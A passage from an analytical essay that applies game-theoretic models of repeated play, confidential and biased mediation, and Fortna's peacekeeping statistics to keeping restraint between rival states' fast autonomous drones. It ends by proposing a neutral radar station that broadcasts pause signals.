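False reports do more damage than the table shows. If 1% of peaceful rounds produce a false report, an agreement backed by permanent retaliation lasts 100 rounds on average. That is almost two years at one encounter a week, but less than two minutes for agents that exchange a move every second. Retaliating for a limited time lets the agreement recover. If every breach is detected, this requires only a slightly higher weight than permanent retaliation does, 0.62 for two rounds of retaliation and 0.54 for three.

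Fast agents can respond to each other within a second, and few owners value the next second less than this one, so impatience is not an obstacle to cooperation. But patience doesn't help if a single exchange can decide who controls a contested strait.

The 1972 naval agreement suited this kind of enforcement because the same navies met repeatedly and a captain gained little from a single close pass. The battlefield breaker is a poor fit because it would have to work during a war, when a breach may bring a decisive gain and there may be no later encounters to worry about. CNAS noted in 2021 that restraint in earlier wars often collapsed once fighting was under way, even when both sides had wanted it.

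### A mediator who cannot compel anyone

A third party that cannot use force can still change what the two sides know. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) proves that a mediator who can only make proposals can prevent as many wars as an arbitrator whose decisions are binding.

Suppose the strait is worth 100 points and a war would destroy 15 of them. Each state is equally likely to be strong or weak, and knows only its own strength. Evenly matched states would expect 42.5 points each from a war. A strong state would expect 60 from fighting a weak one, which would get 25. Splitting the strait equally fails, because a strong state that doesn't know its opponent's strength expects 51.25 points from war and only 50 from the split.

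The mediator asks each state in private how strong it is, and then follows a plan that both know in advance:

| Private reports | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 60–40 for the strong state five times in eight, and 50–50 otherwise |
| Both strong | Proposes 50–50 half the time, and otherwise quits, which means war |

A strong state that receives an offer of 50 cannot tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. There is a 3/7 chance that the opponent is weak, so the state expects 3/7 × 60 + 4/7 × 42.5 = 50 points from fighting, the same as the offer. A weak state has no reason to pose as strong, because the mediator might then quit and leave it at war with a strong opponent. It averages about 46.9 points whether it bluffs or is honest.

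An arbitrator would award the strong state 56.25 points every time it faced a weak one, which is the average of the mediator's two proposals. The mediator cannot propose 56.25, because the offer would reveal that the opponent was weak and the strong state would fight for 60. The mediator therefore relies on secrecy to keep the strong state from fighting, while the arbitrator relies on enforcement.

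| Arrangement | Chance of war |
|---|---|
| The best fixed proposal, with no exchange of information | 50% |
| Direct talks in which both sides tell the truth | 20% |
| Confidential mediation | 12.5% |
| Binding arbitration | 12.5% |

Direct talks do worse because a weak state has to admit its weakness to its opponent. Deterring bluffs then requires the talks to break down more often when both sides claim to be strong.

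The result is weaker evidence against enforcement than it seems, because the arbitrator in the model cannot check the reports or force the states to take part. An operator that could compel both states would impose an equal split and prevent every war. The model also ends once both sides accept a settlement, so whether they keep to it still depends on how much weight they give to the future.

Hörner and colleagues assume that the mediator is unbiased, knows only what the two sides report, keeps their reports secret, and can commit to quitting. The last assumption is the most demanding, because a mediator who wants peace will be tempted to try one more proposal instead. If the states expect this, bluffing becomes safe, and mediation may work no better than direct talks. The kind of private information matters too. In earlier research, Fey and Ramsay found that mediation had no advantage over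 direct talks when the private information was about each state's own cost of war and not about who would win.

### The case for a biased mediator

Mediators often learn things from their own sources, such as intelligence services, that the parties have not told them. Kydd (2002), in *Which Side Are You On?*, asks when a state will believe what such a mediator says about its opponent.

In his model, one state is content with the status quo and has to decide how much to concede to a neighbour that may be willing to fight. The mediator has imperfect information about the neighbour's resolve and can share it. If the state believes the neighbour is unlikely to fight, it concedes less, and war becomes more likely.

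A mediator who cares only about avoiding war has a reason to lie. In Kydd's illustrative example, if the mediator thinks the neighbour is probably unwilling to fight, telling the state so creates a 20% chance of war, while claiming the opposite cuts the chance to about 3%. The mediator would therefore always warn that the neighbour will fight. The state knows this, so it ignores the warning even when it is true.

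A mediator who favours the state it is advising wants that state to get a good deal, so it would say if the neighbour were weak. This makes its warnings that the neighbour is strong credible. With the same numbers, if a war would hurt the mediator as much as the state, its warnings are credible only if it cares at least 78% as much about the state's share as the state does. Above 138%, it will urge a tough line even when it expects a fight, so the state should again ignore it.

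Kydd's two cases are the Falklands and Kosovo. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the islands. Galtieri did not believe it, and Haig later wrote that his own sympathy had been with the British. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, to accept NATO's terms for Kosovo. Russia was known to favour Serbia, so its warning of a ground invasion was credible. The cases fit the theory, but they differ in other ways. NATO had already been bombing Serbia for more than two months, and the bombing may have done more than Chernomyrdin to persuade Milošević.

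NATO had good reason to welcome a mediator who leaned towards Serbia, since only such a mediator could convince Serbia that NATO was serious. A bluffing state has more to fear from mediation, but in the model it will still accept the mediator if refusing would look like an attempt to hide its weakness.

A mediator who is believed does not always prevent war. In the numerical example, honest mediation leaves the average chance of war the same as it would be without a mediator, because the advice encourages a tougher demand as often as a milder one. Mediation raises the risk if the state would otherwise have conceded nearly everything, and lowers it if the state would have conceded little or nothing. Kydd expects mediators to work mainly in disputes where nobody is conceding much, which is plausible but not a result of the model.

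The two models seem to disagree about neutrality because they give the mediator different jobs.

| | Hörner and colleagues | Kydd |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the mediator's information | Private reports from both sides | Its own knowledge of one side |
| What it can commit to in advance | A plan that includes quitting | Nothing |
| Why it helps | It hides one side's weakness | The side it favours trusts its warnings |
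| When it fails | It cannot bring itself to quit | It cares only about avoiding war |

In both models, a mediator who will do anything to avoid the current war is of little use. The remedy is a binding plan in one model and a mediator who favors one side in the other.

Using a program as the mediator could make the binding plan easier. Both states could inspect its code and confirm that it quits when the plan requires, which nobody can confirm about a diplomat. They would also need some assurance that the inspected code was what actually ran, and that neither side could read the other's reports.

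An observer has less need of bias to be credible when it reports facts that a sensor can record. Kydd allows that a neutral expert may be credible when both sides are uncertain about the same outside fact, or when the expert has a reputation to protect. Reputation is a weak safeguard for claims about resolve, because if a warning leads a state to back down, nobody finds out whether its neighbour would have fought. But other records can later confirm or contradict a report that five drones are south of the line. Over the strait, then, a neutral party should probably report positions and leave judgements about resolve to a government that the listener trusts.

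### Peacekeepers and the harder cases

Most of the evidence on whether outsiders can help keep a peace comes from civil wars. Virginia Page Fortna's *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (2004) follows 115 periods of peace in or after civil wars since 1944 and records whether the same parties went back to war. It concludes that peacekeepers improve the chances of lasting peace but do not guarantee it, although the simplest comparison seems to contradict this.

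| Group | War resumed without peacekeepers | War resumed with peacekeepers |
|---|---|---|
| All cases, any peacekeepers | 31 of 74 (42%) | 16 of 41 (39%) |
| All cases, UN peacekeepers only | 34 of 85 (40%) | 13 of 30 (43%) |
| After the Cold War, no clear winner, UN only | 8 of 16 (50%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The first two rows are biased against peacekeeping because the UN does not send peacekeepers to wars at random. It seldom sends them after one side has won outright, and peace usually lasts longer after such a victory. The last row leaves out victories, and the missions look better there, though 39 cases are too few to be sure.

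To deal with the problem more fully, Fortna first studied where missions go. Missions with the warring parties' consent mostly followed wars that ended without a winner. They were also less likely after a formal treaty than after an informal truce, so they were not simply sent to places where both sides had already committed to peace. She then compared how long peace lasted, controlling for the war's outcome, death toll and length, the country's wealth and several other things that make peace harder to keep.

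This method corrects only for differences that researchers have measured. If peacekeepers went where leaders privately wanted peace, some of the effect attributed to the missions would be due to the leaders' intentions. A gap in the data biases the results in the other direction, because researchers most easily miss short ceasefires that collapsed without peacekeepers. Including them would make the missions look more effective.

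The effect of mission type is harder to assess. War resumed after 2 of 8 missions by unarmed observers and after 6 of 13 missions with a mandate to impose peace by force. These numbers are too small to show which type works better. Every enforcement mission in the data also went to a war with at least three factions, and such wars are harder to settle.

Later research has also compared missions with one another. Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2016), in *United Nations peacekeeping dynamics and duration post civil conflict peace*, used detailed records of who served in each UN mission. They argued that the number and type of personnel affect how well the UN can keep the peace, and that comparing places with and without a mission gives planners little guidance.

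These results may not carry over to rival states, because consent-based missions were much rarer in countries with large armies. Fortna notes that India, Nigeria, Mexico and the Philippines resisted peacekeepers in their own civil wars, even though they sent troops to missions elsewhere. States that can fill a strait with armed drones are likely to be just as reluctant.

### In place before the encounter

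The shortest peace in Fortna's data lasted 51 days. Agents that exchange a move every second would get through 4.4 million rounds in that time, and a mission sent after they started fighting would arrive long after the fight had ended. Her study measures whether outsiders help keep a peace, not whether they can stop a fight that has started. Anything that will help with fast agents has to be in place before a fight starts, as the American sensors were in the Sinai.

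Suppose both states accept a neutral radar station on an island in the strait. It broadcasts the positions of all drones every ten seconds. If the number of armed craft exceeds an agreed limit, it also broadcasts a pause signal, and each drone's own program turns it towards home. The station can't force a drone to turn, but both states know within ten seconds whether the other side's drones have turned. At 40 metres per second, a drone that ignores the signal flies 400 metres before the other side can respond.

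This pause is easier to keep than the one in the battlefield treaty because a side gains little by breaking it. In the repeated game, cutting the extra gain from a breach from 9 points to 1 lowers the weight each side must give to future payoffs, for the agreement to hold, from 0.9 to 0.5. Frequent reports and a gradual withdrawal reduce the gain without any new power to punish, but they don't help against a weapon that can decide the conflict in less than ten seconds.

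The states would also have to agree on what a drone does when it loses the signal. Either state can jam the station, which forces a pause if drones are set to pause without a signal and prevents one if they are set to carry on. A rule that drones turn away for a minute and then resume the patrol limits what a jammer can gain, but a state that keeps jamming could still keep the strait clear of drones that follow the rule.

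The pause would give the slower methods time to work. Officials could compare the station's record with their own, a mediator could meet each side in private, and a government could decide whether to retaliate. CNAS warns that autonomous craft will follow their programming even when it no longer matches what a commander wants, which limits leaders' options in a crisis. This partly helps a pause, because a drone will turn back even if its commander wants to continue. But the owner can rewrite the program before the next encounter, so the agreement still depends on both governments wanting it to last.

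Rival cyber agents would be harder to monitor. No island station can detect them, so an observer would need sensors inside both states' networks, which is where an attacker would most want sensors.
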